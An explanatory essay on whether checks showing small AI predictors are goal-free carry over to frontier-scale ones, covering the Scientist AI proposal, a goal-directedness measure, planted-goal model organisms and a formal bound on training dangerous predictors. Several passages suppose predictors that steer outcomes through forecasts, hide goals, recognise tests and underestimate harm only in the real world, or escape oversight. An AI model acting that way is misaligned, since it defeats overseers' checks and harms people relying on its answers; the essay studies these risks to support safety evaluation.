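# Does evidence that small predictors have no goals carry over to frontier-scale ones?

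## Goal-free predictors and the checks that only small networks allow

A predictor is a system that takes a question and a context and returns a probability for the answer. For example, a weather model might use today's pressure charts to give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a neural network might use trial reports to give the probability that a drug lowers blood pressure. The leading AI systems of 2026 increasingly work as agents instead, choosing one action after another in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers think the worst risks of very capable AI come from goals, since staying switched on and gathering resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. These researchers propose building powerful predictors with no goals of their own.

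It is hard to establish that a given network has no goals. If the network is small enough, a tester can compare every answer it could give with the correct one, or trace how it arrives at each. Nobody can do either with a network the size of the leading models. So the strongest evidence comes from networks that nobody is worried about, and how much of it carries over to the leading models is an open question.

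### The Scientist AI

One detailed proposal for such a predictor is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, developed it with colleagues at several universities and at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. One component of Scientist AI generates theories that explain the data, and a second answers questions by weighing those theories.

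Under this plan, the correct answers come from a posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a starting belief (the prior) and a fixed body of data. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100, rain leaves the grass wet nine times in ten, and something else (a sprinkler, dew) wets it on a fifth of the dry days. The grass is wet on 27 rainy days and 14 dry ones, so the probability of rain given wet grass is 27/41, or about 66%. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to show that predicting an effect from its cause is easy but inferring the cause from the effect is hard. The inference requires adding up every other way the grass could have got wet, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts the question leaves unstated.

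In the Scientist AI, the unknowns include the theories themselves. The prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description, and theories that explain the data well then gain weight. The answer to a question is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Nobody can compute that average over a realistic set of theories, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it. Such a network is called an inference network, and most of its computation happens once, in training, so it doesn't have to repeat the full inference for each question.

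Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalise the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor is a function Q that assigns each question y in a context x a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. It is stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the current question. Training minimises a quantity that reaches zero only when Q agrees with the posterior on every question.

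Before training, a pipeline rewrites ordinary text as attributed claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source wrote this in a certain year, and the predictor treats the shape of the Earth as an unknown to estimate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* (2026), LawZero's plain-language overview, that an internet flooded with flat-Earth pages would then mostly improve the network's model of the people who write them. When a question comes in, another learned component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as a proof sketch for a question about a theorem. The predictor estimates how likely these statements are and averages over them.

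Separate code, the scaffold, takes all actions, and people can read and audit it. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding the answer. If the estimated increase is above a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. According to the 2025 plan, researchers had so far tried the underlying inference methods only on short theories about particular domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models (the most capable of their day). Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing the components "at increasing scales".

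### What "goal-free" means

A predictor is goal-free if nothing selects its answers for their effects on the world. It may still answer questions about goals, plans and consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues call nearly the same property "disinterested" and try to secure it by training the network without any signal that rewards, penalises or ranks a version of it for the effects of deploying that version.

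Accuracy alone does not make a predictor goal-free. The 2026 paper gives a toy case in which a number moves one step up or down at each tick, and the chance of a step up equals whatever probability the predictor announces, provided this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any announcement in that range is correct once made. A predictor that announces 3/4 whenever the number is below 50 and 1/4 whenever it is above is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it also moves the number to 50 and keeps it nearby.

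Forecasts of elections and market prices can have a weaker version of this effect, which researchers call performative prediction. The Scientist AI's designers respond by training the predictor only on questions of the form "if the announced answer were q, how likely would Y be?" and having explicit rules in the scaffold choose q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

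Predicting an agent, imitating one and being one are also different, though they can look alike from outside. Suppose a fraudster phones someone to get a bank code. A predictor might assign a 95% probability to the caller asking for the code within five minutes. An imitator produces the caller's likely next line. An agent with the fraudster's goal picks whichever line gets the code.

A language model trained only to continue human text is rewarded only for imitating that text. But humans are agents, so a model that samples human-like text will often behave like an agent too when the context sets up a goal. If it imitates a fraudster well, it can do the same harm as a real one. This is a large part of why the Scientist AI's designers attribute claims to sources. A fraudster's words then count as evidence about the fraudster, and nothing leads the network to continue them in the same voice.

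### How a goal could arise unasked

Developers can put a goal into a network without intending to, most obviously by using a training signal that depends on outcomes. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 plan that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its forecasts might do well by making the world more predictable. The rules in the 2026 paper exclude such signals, including fairly subtle ones. For example, developers may not choose between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out after release.

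Another route is through the network's own computation. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that a learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score well on an objective. It might find a network that itself searches through possible plans according to some objective. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser, the searching network a mesa-optimiser, and the general phenomenon learned optimisation.

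A network's objective can differ from that of the base optimiser that produced it, so the optimiser's safety properties may not transfer to the network. We also can't tell from good results whether a network is searching. A table of memorised chess moves involves no search, but it may give the same move as a program that looks ahead in every position the table covers.

A predictor may be asked what a competent planner will do, and the most efficient way to answer may be for it to do some planning. A network that learns to plan for this purpose contains a search, but it can still be goal-free if it uses the search only to find the answer. The worry is that the same machinery could begin to shape answers according to the effects they would have.

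Bengio and colleagues reply to this objection that a hidden optimiser would have to distort many safety-relevant answers in a coordinated way, and they argue that such patterns are rare among networks of similar accuracy. This argument is the basis of a formal bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor. They concede one remaining concern, that an optimiser in the weights might produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

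### Goal-directedness comes in degrees

Bengio and colleagues treat agency, including goal-directedness, as a matter of degree along three dimensions: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness. In their account, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine prefers winning, while a classifier trained only to fit its data has no preference. They say the classifier does have a preference, however, if someone doubles the weight on one class. Someone who doubles the weight on "tumour" usually does so because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and the classifier's probabilities then reflect that judgment.

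MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, attach a number to the idea. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from supposing it pursues some goal, compared with supposing it chooses at random. To compute it for a single decision:

1. Pick a utility function U, which scores outcomes.
2. Consider a family of imaginary pursuers of U, each of which chooses option d in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected U of d in s). At β = 0 the pursuer chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.
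3. Find the β that best predicts the real system's choices.
4. Take the average log-probability that this best pursuer gives to the real choices, and subtract the average log-probability from a uniform guess.

In their running example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting pursuer also does so 80% of the time, which gives an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure registers reliable avoidance as strongly as reliable pursuit.)

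If the measure were applied to a predictor, the "choice" would be the announced probability and the outcome would be a later event, such as whether a bank fails. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, and they warn that computing it may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. The measure also requires running alternative policies in the system's environment, which is difficult when that environment is a banking system.

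The tester must also name the right outcome in advance. Any deterministic system can score as maximally goal-directed when measured against its own outputs, so that score is uninformative. A strongly goal-directed system can also score near zero if the tester picks the wrong outcome. A high score on a sensible outcome is therefore real evidence of a goal, but a low score shows little unless the tester has some reason to think the list of outcomes was complete.

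### Three kinds of check and three kinds of scale

MEG and comparing a predictor's answers with the correct probabilities are both behavioural checks, which use only what a system does. Internal checks examine the computation behind the answers, for example by altering part of a network and recording what changes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that internal checks might identify which variables a system's goals concern, in a way that still holds when circumstances change, though in 2024 they judged the field to be at an early stage. A third kind of check is an argument from the training procedure. If no training signal depended on the effects of an answer, nothing in training directly favoured networks that steer.

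All three become harder to carry out or verify as predictors grow, but "grow" can refer to three different quantities. People usually mean network size together with the computation spent on training. Another is the hypothesis space, the set of explanations of the data that a predictor can represent and weigh, which can grow very quickly while the problem still looks small. There are 29,281 ways to draw cause-and-effect arrows among five variables without making a loop, and about 4.2 × 10^18 among ten.

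Test-time computation is computation used on a question after training, such as written reasoning, repeated sampling or extra internal steps. It can vary without any change to the trained network. The Explainer, for example, could average over ten proposed explanations or ten thousand.

### Ten variables and a hundred

Suppose a world has ten yes-or-no variables and a known probability for each of its 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Each question has one target variable and a context in which each of the other nine is true, false or unstated, so there are 10 × 3^9 = 196,830 questions. The exact answer is the total probability of the states that fit the context and have a "yes" for the target, divided by the total probability of all states that fit the context. An ordinary laptop can compute every answer and compare it with the network's.

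For a stateless predictor, that list is its entire behaviour on these questions, so no rare, untested context remains in which it might answer differently. If every error is tiny, the network has almost no room to steer outcomes. If some errors are larger, the tester can check the complete set for a lean towards one outcome.

The list covers only the network as tested, so adding an Explainer or more steps of reasoning makes a new function that needs a new list. A perfect match shows that these answers contain no sign of search, but a search could still be running inside the network.

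The method fails quickly as variables are added:

| Yes-or-no variables | Possible states | Questions | Time at a billion questions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 196,830 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.3 × 10^10 | 23 seconds |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2.1 × 10^15 | 24 days |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^20 | about 5,100 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.7 × 10^49 | 5 × 10^32 years |

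A faster computer would add a few more rows at best, because each extra variable slightly more than triples the work. The Scientist AI's variables are statements in natural language, mathematics and code, and Bengio and colleagues describe the number of questions its predictor must answer as "typically astronomically large".

Besides lacking the time to check every case, testers of larger predictors lack correct answers to check against. The ten-variable test assumes that someone knows the probability of every state. If the network has to infer those probabilities from data, the exact posterior is an average over hypotheses, which the tester must also compute. This is feasible for many small problems, either because there are few hypotheses or because the problem's structure allows shortcuts. It isn't feasible for a predictor that weighs open-ended theories about the world.

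A large predictor can only be checked by sampling. A tester who draws a million questions at random and finds no bad answers can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in a million answers are bad. With 100 variables, there could still be up to about 5 × 10^43 bad answers, and a network that steered only in rare contexts would very likely pass the test.

The tester also needs something to compare the sampled answers with. One option is to build artificial worlds with known probabilities. Another is to test for consistency, for instance that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, but a perfectly consistent predictor can still be wrong. Searching deliberately for bad answers works better than sampling at random. Even so, Bengio and colleagues say that such probes can refute their central premise, that dangerous predictors are rare, but cannot certify it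 without further argument.

Internal checks are also still possible in large networks, but they are weaker, because a researcher can trace only parts of the computation and a goal could be in the rest. Arguments from the training procedure apply in the same way at any size, because they don't depend on checking every question. With ten variables, though, a tester who doubts such an argument can check its conclusion against all 196,830 answers, while with a hundred there are too many answers to check and the tester has to trust the premises.

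## The argument from small networks to large ones, premise by premise

Suppose a laboratory trains fifty small predictors, checks each for goals and finds none. It then uses the same method to train a predictor the size of a leading model, runs whatever version of the check is still feasible, and again finds nothing. The case for calling the large predictor goal-free has four premises:

1. On small networks, the check separates goal-free predictors from goal-directed ones.
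2. The small networks that the laboratory tested were goal-free.
3. Nothing that could carry a goal appears between the small scale and the large one.
4. If something of that kind did appear, the check would still detect it.

The conclusion is that the large predictor has no goals. If premise 2 is true, this conclusion can be false only if premises 3 and 4 both fail, meaning that something new has appeared in the larger network and the check has missed it.

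### What the small networks can show

To know that a check separates goal-directed networks from goal-free ones, a tester needs confirmed examples of both. Goal-free examples are available at small scale, where a tester can inspect every answer of a ten-variable predictor. For goal-directed examples, researchers usually build a planted-goal model, a network they deliberately train to have a hidden goal or behaviour.

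Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain how such examples can mislead. They write about deception, but the problem is much the same for goals. An opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector that catches this trained reflex might still miss strategic deception.

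Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to distinguish a planted goal from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining works. A tester could similarly change which answers would serve a predictor's planted goal. If the network keeps giving the same wrong answers after they stop serving that goal, the researchers have planted a reflex.

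*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work from the same year which found that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. So a 95% catch rate on one set of planted goals may not hold for another set, even in models of the same size.

Premise 2 has better support, at least as far as behaviour goes. But a small network might lack goals only because it is too small to have one. If none of a predictor's ten variables depends on what it announces, it has nothing to steer, so its lack of goal-directed behaviour is no evidence about the training method. The informative small networks are those that could represent a goal and had some opportunity to serve it but didn't, like the predictor that could have held a number near 50 through its own forecasts.

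### The network and the instrument

Premise 3 is about the network and premise 4 is about the instrument, and medicine has examples of each kind of failure happening alone. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes benoxaprofen, a drug that proved effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients. The trials' measurements were sound, but the older patients were different because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have reduced liver function.

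A test can also become less accurate when the disease has not changed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 97% of uninfected people. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%, because many people there are borderline cases. If a tenth of patients are infected, the chance that someone with a negative result is infected rises from 0.3% to 3.3%.

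Real tests vary in this way too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with lower blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times more likely in a diseased patient than in a healthy one, but only about 4 times more likely among people with higher blood pressure. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* reports a related effect in microscope tests for a stomach bacterium. Planted-goal models may resemble the hospital patients, since researchers want the goal to be strong enough that they can be sure it is there.

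Either premise can also fail on its own for predictors. Suppose the large network develops a goal that no small one had, and the check flags it. Premise 3 has failed, but the laboratory knows about the goal. Suppose instead that the large network has no goal but does its important computation in layers that the check doesn't cover. The clean result is true only by luck, because the laboratory would have got the same result if there had been a goal.

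The dangerous case is when both premises fail, and a single change could cause both to fail. A network that becomes able to model its developers gains an ability it could use to pursue a goal, and it may also be able to recognise a test. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on whether AI systems improve smoothly or in jumps, describes a "discrete world" with a sharp boundary between weak systems, which are not competently deceptive, and strong ones, whose deception people cannot notice. In that world, trends and safety techniques usually don't carry over from weak systems to strong ones. If abilities grow gradually, researchers will probably see clumsy goals and clumsy concealment first, and have a chance to fix the test.

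### What a clean result is worth

The force of a check is how much its result should change one's belief about whether a network has goals. When a network passes, the force is the share of goal-free networks that pass divided by the share of goal-directed networks that pass. Nobody knows these shares for large predictors, but invented numbers can illustrate the calculation.

If 100 of 1,000 networks have goals and the check catches 95% of them, 5 pass. If the check also gives a false alarm on 5% of the 900 networks without goals, 855 of those pass. So 5 of the 860 networks with a clean result have goals, or about 0.6%, compared with 10% before the check. A clean result is 19 times as likely for a network without goals as for one with them (95% versus 5%).

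The table keeps false alarms at 5% and changes the other two numbers:

| Chance of a goal before the check | Catch rate | Force of a clean result | Chance of a goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 95% | 19 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 50% | 1.9 | 18% |

If the check catches only 5% of goal-directed networks, it flags them no more often than goal-free ones, so its result is not evidence either way. If it caught fewer than 5%, a clean result would be slight evidence that the network has goals.

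Someone who doubts premise 3 would raise the number in the first column, and someone who doubts premise 4 would lower the number in the second. A laboratory that used its small-scale figures would report a 0.6% risk. If the true figures at large scale were 30% and 50%, the risk would be about thirty times higher, and the laboratory could not tell this from the test result.

The second row also applies to a tester who isn't sure whether the check still works. If the catch rate is equally likely to have stayed at 95% or collapsed to 5%, the average is 50%, and a clean result again leaves a 5.5% chance of a goal. If the chance of collapse is only one in ten, a clean result leaves a 1.6% chance of a goal. Making the check perfect on small networks would only lower this to 1.1%, so finding out whether the check works on large ones is more useful at that point.

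The laboratory could make up for a weak check by running several, if they are independent enough. Five independent checks that each catch half of goal-directed networks have a combined force of 1.9^5, or about 25, which is better than the original 19. But behavioural checks may not be independent, because a network that can recognise when someone is testing it could defeat all five at once.

### A property, an accuracy or a trend

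People who reason from small networks to large ones may extrapolate a property of the network, the accuracy of a check, or a trend in some measurement. Each kind of extrapolation needs different support.

To extrapolate a property from a small network to a large one, we need to know why the small network has it and have grounds for thinking that the same reason applies to the large one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested a simple case. Attention heads are the components a language model uses to draw on earlier text, and some of them attend mostly to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. Trott looked for such heads in four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs from different random starts at each size.

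The heads appeared at about the same point in every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their location varied much more, even among models of the same size. So someone who had studied only the smallest model could have predicted that the largest would develop such a head, and roughly when, but checking a fixed layer would often have missed it. Attending to the previous token helps with predicting the next one, which is a plausible reason the heads appeared so regularly.

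The corresponding reason for an absence of goals would be that nothing in training rewards an answer for its effects. But the absence of goals is harder to extrapolate than the presence of an attention head. A researcher can confirm the head by finding it again in the large model, but confirming that the model has no goals requires ruling out every form a goal might take, including forms that no small network has.

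Extrapolating a check's accuracy to larger networks requires either confirmed examples at that scale or a reason to think that goals there would look like the planted ones. Smith and colleagues allow that detectors built on simple deception might generalise to strategic deception. But they object that nobody can currently test whether a detector has generalised, and that developers would need evidence that it had before pausing a deployment because of its result.

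Extrapolating a trend requires measurements at several scales and some reason to expect the curve to continue. In Anthropic's *forecasting rare behaviors*, researchers found that the risk from the most dangerous queries sent to a model follows a power law as the number of queries grows, and they used about 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The underlying paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), warns that the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation set. The forecast extends across numbers of queries, not model sizes, so it offers little support for extending a curve from small models to large ones.

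There may also be no trend to extend. If every small predictor scores zero for goals, the scores fit a line that stays at zero as well as they fit one that starts to rise just beyond the largest network tested. Researchers would learn more from small predictors with a slight, measurable lean towards some outcome. The share of networks found to have goals also depends on how well the check works. If the share that have goals doubled while the proportion of them that the check detects halved, the graph would stay flat.

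### The extrapolator's circle

All three kinds of extrapolation require some knowledge of the large network, and people study small ones because that knowledge is hard to get. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about when a causal finding in one population holds in another. To know that rats are a good guide to whether a substance causes cancer in humans, it seems that researchers must already know what the substance does in humans, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

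One way out is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book prompted by research on language models, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least. By this standard, a laboratory that had never looked inside its large predictor would have a strong case for applying findings from small ones to it.

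Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first learn the mechanism in the model population, step by step, and then compare it with the target's mechanism only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. Comparing a late stage is often enough, since earlier differences matter only if they cause later ones.

His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but, as far as researchers found, not in mice. People exposed to it get more cancer, but that correlation could have another cause, and a trial on humans would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. In rats, the product also bound to DNA in liver cells and caused a particular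 mutation, which researchers could reproduce in human cells in a dish. They concluded that humans were more like rats than mice.

Howick and colleagues argue that this falls back into the circle, because the comparison relied on studies of human samples, which made the rat studies redundant. That seems too strong. The human samples showed how human tissue handles the toxin, but nobody observed tumours growing in them. The evidence linking damaged DNA to cancer came from the rat studies.

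The objection that researchers can miss a mechanism altogether is more serious. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected, so nobody would have listed it among the stages to compare.

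Steel's method is also better at showing that a harm carries over than at showing that none will appear. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that his central theorem supports conclusions such as "aflatoxin causes cancer in humans", for which it is enough that the mechanism operates undisrupted in some people. But the conclusion that a large predictor has no goals could be false because of a single missed mechanism.

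### Stages at which predictors could differ

For a trained predictor such as the Scientist AI, the stages are the training data, the objective, the optimiser's search, the trained network, the computation the network performs on each question, and the answers that the scaffold releases.

The training signal is the easiest stage to compare, because the same objective can train a ten-variable predictor and a very large one, and an auditor can read the code and the rules for choosing between saved versions. Bengio and colleagues set a formal requirement that training not favour one of several equally likely futures over another. They concede that this is difficult to certify from a network's behaviour, but think developers should be able to build it into the objective.

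The training data will differ more. In a ten-variable test, every record can be true and come from a known distribution. A large predictor learns from text by people who have goals, so the argument depends heavily on the step that rewrites their words as attributed claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Testers could at least sample the rewritten records from a large training run and look for opinions recorded as facts.

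The most worrying differences between small and large networks are in what the optimiser finds and how the network uses extra computation on a question. A ten-variable predictor has little use for planning, but one that forecasts the moves of a competent planner might find it very useful. These stages are also the hardest to observe in a large network, so Steel's advice would be to compare the networks at later stages.

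To cause a harm that the designers have specified, a predictor with a hidden goal would have to underestimate that harm when queried by the scaffold before a release. These estimates are a bottleneck, like the DNA damage in the aflatoxin case, and a tester can examine them without knowing where in the network a goal might be. The tester could give both small and large predictors harm questions about artificial worlds with known probabilities and look for estimates that are consistently too low.

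The bottleneck only covers harms that someone thought to specify, so a predictor could steer towards an unlisted outcome and the scaffold would never check for it. A large network might also recognise the test questions. If it could tell an artificial world from the real one, it might estimate harm correctly in the artificial world and underestimate it in the real one, which a ten-variable predictor could not learn to do.

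## A proposed guarantee that does not depend on size

A theorem that covered predictors of every size would leave laboratories with much less need to extrapolate from small ones. Bengio and colleagues offer such a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, so very few predictors of any given accuracy would cause it. They also argue that training would not favor those few, because nothing in it depends on the consequences of a predictor's answers.

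Before the theorem, Bengio (2025) argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of possible predictors. The 2026 work defines "dangerous", proves the limit, and states what else must be true for the limit to be low.

### Training that is blind to consequences

The designers' rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers applies to training code, where an auditor could miss a signal that nobody added on purpose. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a mathematical condition, consequence-invariance. It works by taking two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as a coin landing heads or tails next year, and swapping them everywhere while leaving the past unchanged. Every predictor then has a twin that gives the same answers with heads and tails exchanged.

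Training is consequence-invariant if twins have the same loss and a training step is as likely to turn predictor A into predictor B as to turn A's twin into B's twin. If training favoured predictors whose forecasts made heads more likely, it would have to disfavour their twins, whose forecasts make tails more likely, so it would fail this condition.

The exchange leaves the exact posterior unchanged because it alters neither the prior nor the data. It almost always changes a partly trained network, since the network's errors are asymmetric. The requirement therefore applies to the training process and not to each intermediate network.

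A predictor could use its own forecasts to hold a number near 50. The condition limits this if the world behaves the same when positive and negative values are swapped. A consequence-invariant predictor must then pull the number towards −50 exactly as it pulls it towards 50, so it cannot bring the number to 50 from every starting point. It could still hold the number at zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

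### Dangerous predictors and loss bands

The designers name a harm, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the scaffold's harm check raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with never releasing an answer. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Suppose H has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the system never answers, and A_safe is 0.69, which means the odds roughly double. A predictor is then dangerous if deploying it raises the chance of H above about 2 in 1,000.

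This definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior rather than real-world probabilities, so a predictor that triggers a hazard does not count as dangerous if the data contain no hint of that hazard. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

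Even if dangerous predictors are rare among all possible networks, training could still produce one. Accurate predictors are vanishingly rare among random networks too, yet successful training produces them. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare predictors of similar accuracy. The training loss is zero for the exact posterior and positive for every other predictor. The authors divide the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width. Predictors with a loss between 0.10 and 0.11, for instance, are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they may err on different questions.

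R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training raises the fraction in any band at any step.

### The bound and its proof

At every step of training, the theorem gives

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof uses the fact that the predictor always lies in exactly one band. The probability that it is dangerous is therefore the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the fraction of predictors there that are dangerous. Each fraction is at most C_bad times its value at initialisation, and that value is at most R_shell. The chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell.

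For example, suppose that before training, at most one in a billion predictors in any band was dangerous, and that training multiplied this fraction by at most a thousand in every band. The chance that a training run produces a dangerous predictor would then be at most one in a million.

The proof works for a network of any size, but C_bad and R_shell can vary between networks, so someone would still have to show that their product is small for a large one. Bengio and colleagues require only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach predictors that had no chance of arising at initialisation. If there are finitely many bands, a finite C_bad must exist, because a fraction cannot rise above 1. If R_shell were 10^-20 and C_bad were 10^20, the theorem would still hold, but its limit would be 100%.

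### How the limit changes as predictors grow

To argue that the product is tiny, Bengio and colleagues derive a finer limit for each band B:

fraction dangerous in B at step t ≤ exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H − d_B × Ψ_B).

Let m_H be the number of independent errors that must occur together to cause the harm. Let d_B be the number of independent ways the predictors in the band can be wrong, which is roughly the number of possible questions.

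| Term | What it measures | Expected change with size |
|---|---|---|
| K_B(t) | How far the features that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature, give away which predictors are dangerous | In proportion to m_H at most, not d_B |
| K_B^μ | How much likelier dangerous predictors are at random initialisation than under an even spread over the band | Zero in the ideal case, and possibly negative if initial answers are near 50%; no growth rate given |
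| log N_H | The number of different error patterns that would produce the harm | In proportion to m_H at most, not d_B |
| d_B × Ψ_B | The rarity of any one such pattern, as a rate Ψ_B for each way of being wrong | Grows with d_B, unless Ψ_B shrinks |

If these expectations are right, larger predictors are safer. A plan that requires ten coordinated errors still requires ten when the predictor can answer a trillion more questions, but there are then far more harmless ways to be wrong.

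Bengio and colleagues work out the last term for an isotropic case, in which errors point in all directions equally often. Picture each predictor's errors as an arrow with d_B components, and give all the arrows in a band the same length. The danger score v is the share of an arrow's squared length that lies in the m_H harmful directions. Its average is p = m_H / d_B. The fraction of arrows that score v or more, for any v above p, is at most

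exp(−(d_B / 2) × D), where D = v ln(v / p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − p)).

With m_H = 10 and d_B = 1,000, the average score is 0.01. If causing the harm requires a score of 0.1, then D = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144, the exponent is −72.2 and the limit is about 4 × 10^-32. Adding 10 to the exponent for K_B(t) and another 10 for log N_H would raise the limit to about 2 × 10^-23, which is still negligible.

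The next table keeps m_H at 10 and the dangerous score at 0.1, leaves out the other terms, and varies d_B:

| d_B | Average score | Limit on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 (no protection) |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 7 × 10^-10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^-32 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10^-796 |

The improvement down the table depends on holding the dangerous score at 0.1. If a predictor's average error in each direction stays the same, its total error grows with the number of directions, so a tenth of the total becomes a much larger harmful error. If a fixed amount of error is enough to cause the harm, the dangerous score at d_B = 10,000 is 0.01, and the limit is about 3 × 10^-31 instead of 10^-796. The limit stays near that value as d_B grows further, which would still be ample protection.

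Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm at least a fixed share of the weight in the loss. This keeps the dangerous score from falling as the number of questions grows, provided the harm requires errors on a fixed share of them. If a fixed number of errors is enough, the score can still fall.

### Errors that travel together

A more important assumption is that errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose a great many networks of similar loss lie along the harmful directions, so that the typical score in the band is already 0.1. A score of 0.1 is then unremarkable, so the limit gives no protection at any size. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors line up with such high-volume directions.

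The proposal's own example shows how much depends on whether errors are independent. A predictor acts as the harm check for a mental-health chatbot, and causing severe harm to 100 users takes 100 wrong "safe" verdicts for each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that are dangerous is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. But all 10,000 errors could come from one mistaken rule, for instance that encouraging a user's dependence is harmless. If one predictor in a hundred has learned that rule, the dangerous fraction is one in a hundred.

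The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. In response to the worry about shared mistakes, they argue that a false rule has to stay consistent with paraphrases, implications and contradictions across the whole question space, and that the training objective penalises incoherence. This penalty should work well against a false rule that affects many questions with known answers, but less well where few training questions bear on the rule, as could easily be the case for the effects of a new technology on its users.

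Neural networks are useful largely because they answer many questions from a few learned regularities, so some of their errors will be correlated. It isn't obvious whether this gets better or worse with size. A larger network could learn finer distinctions and make fewer sweeping mistakes, or it could base more of its answers on general rules, so that each remaining mistake affects more answers.

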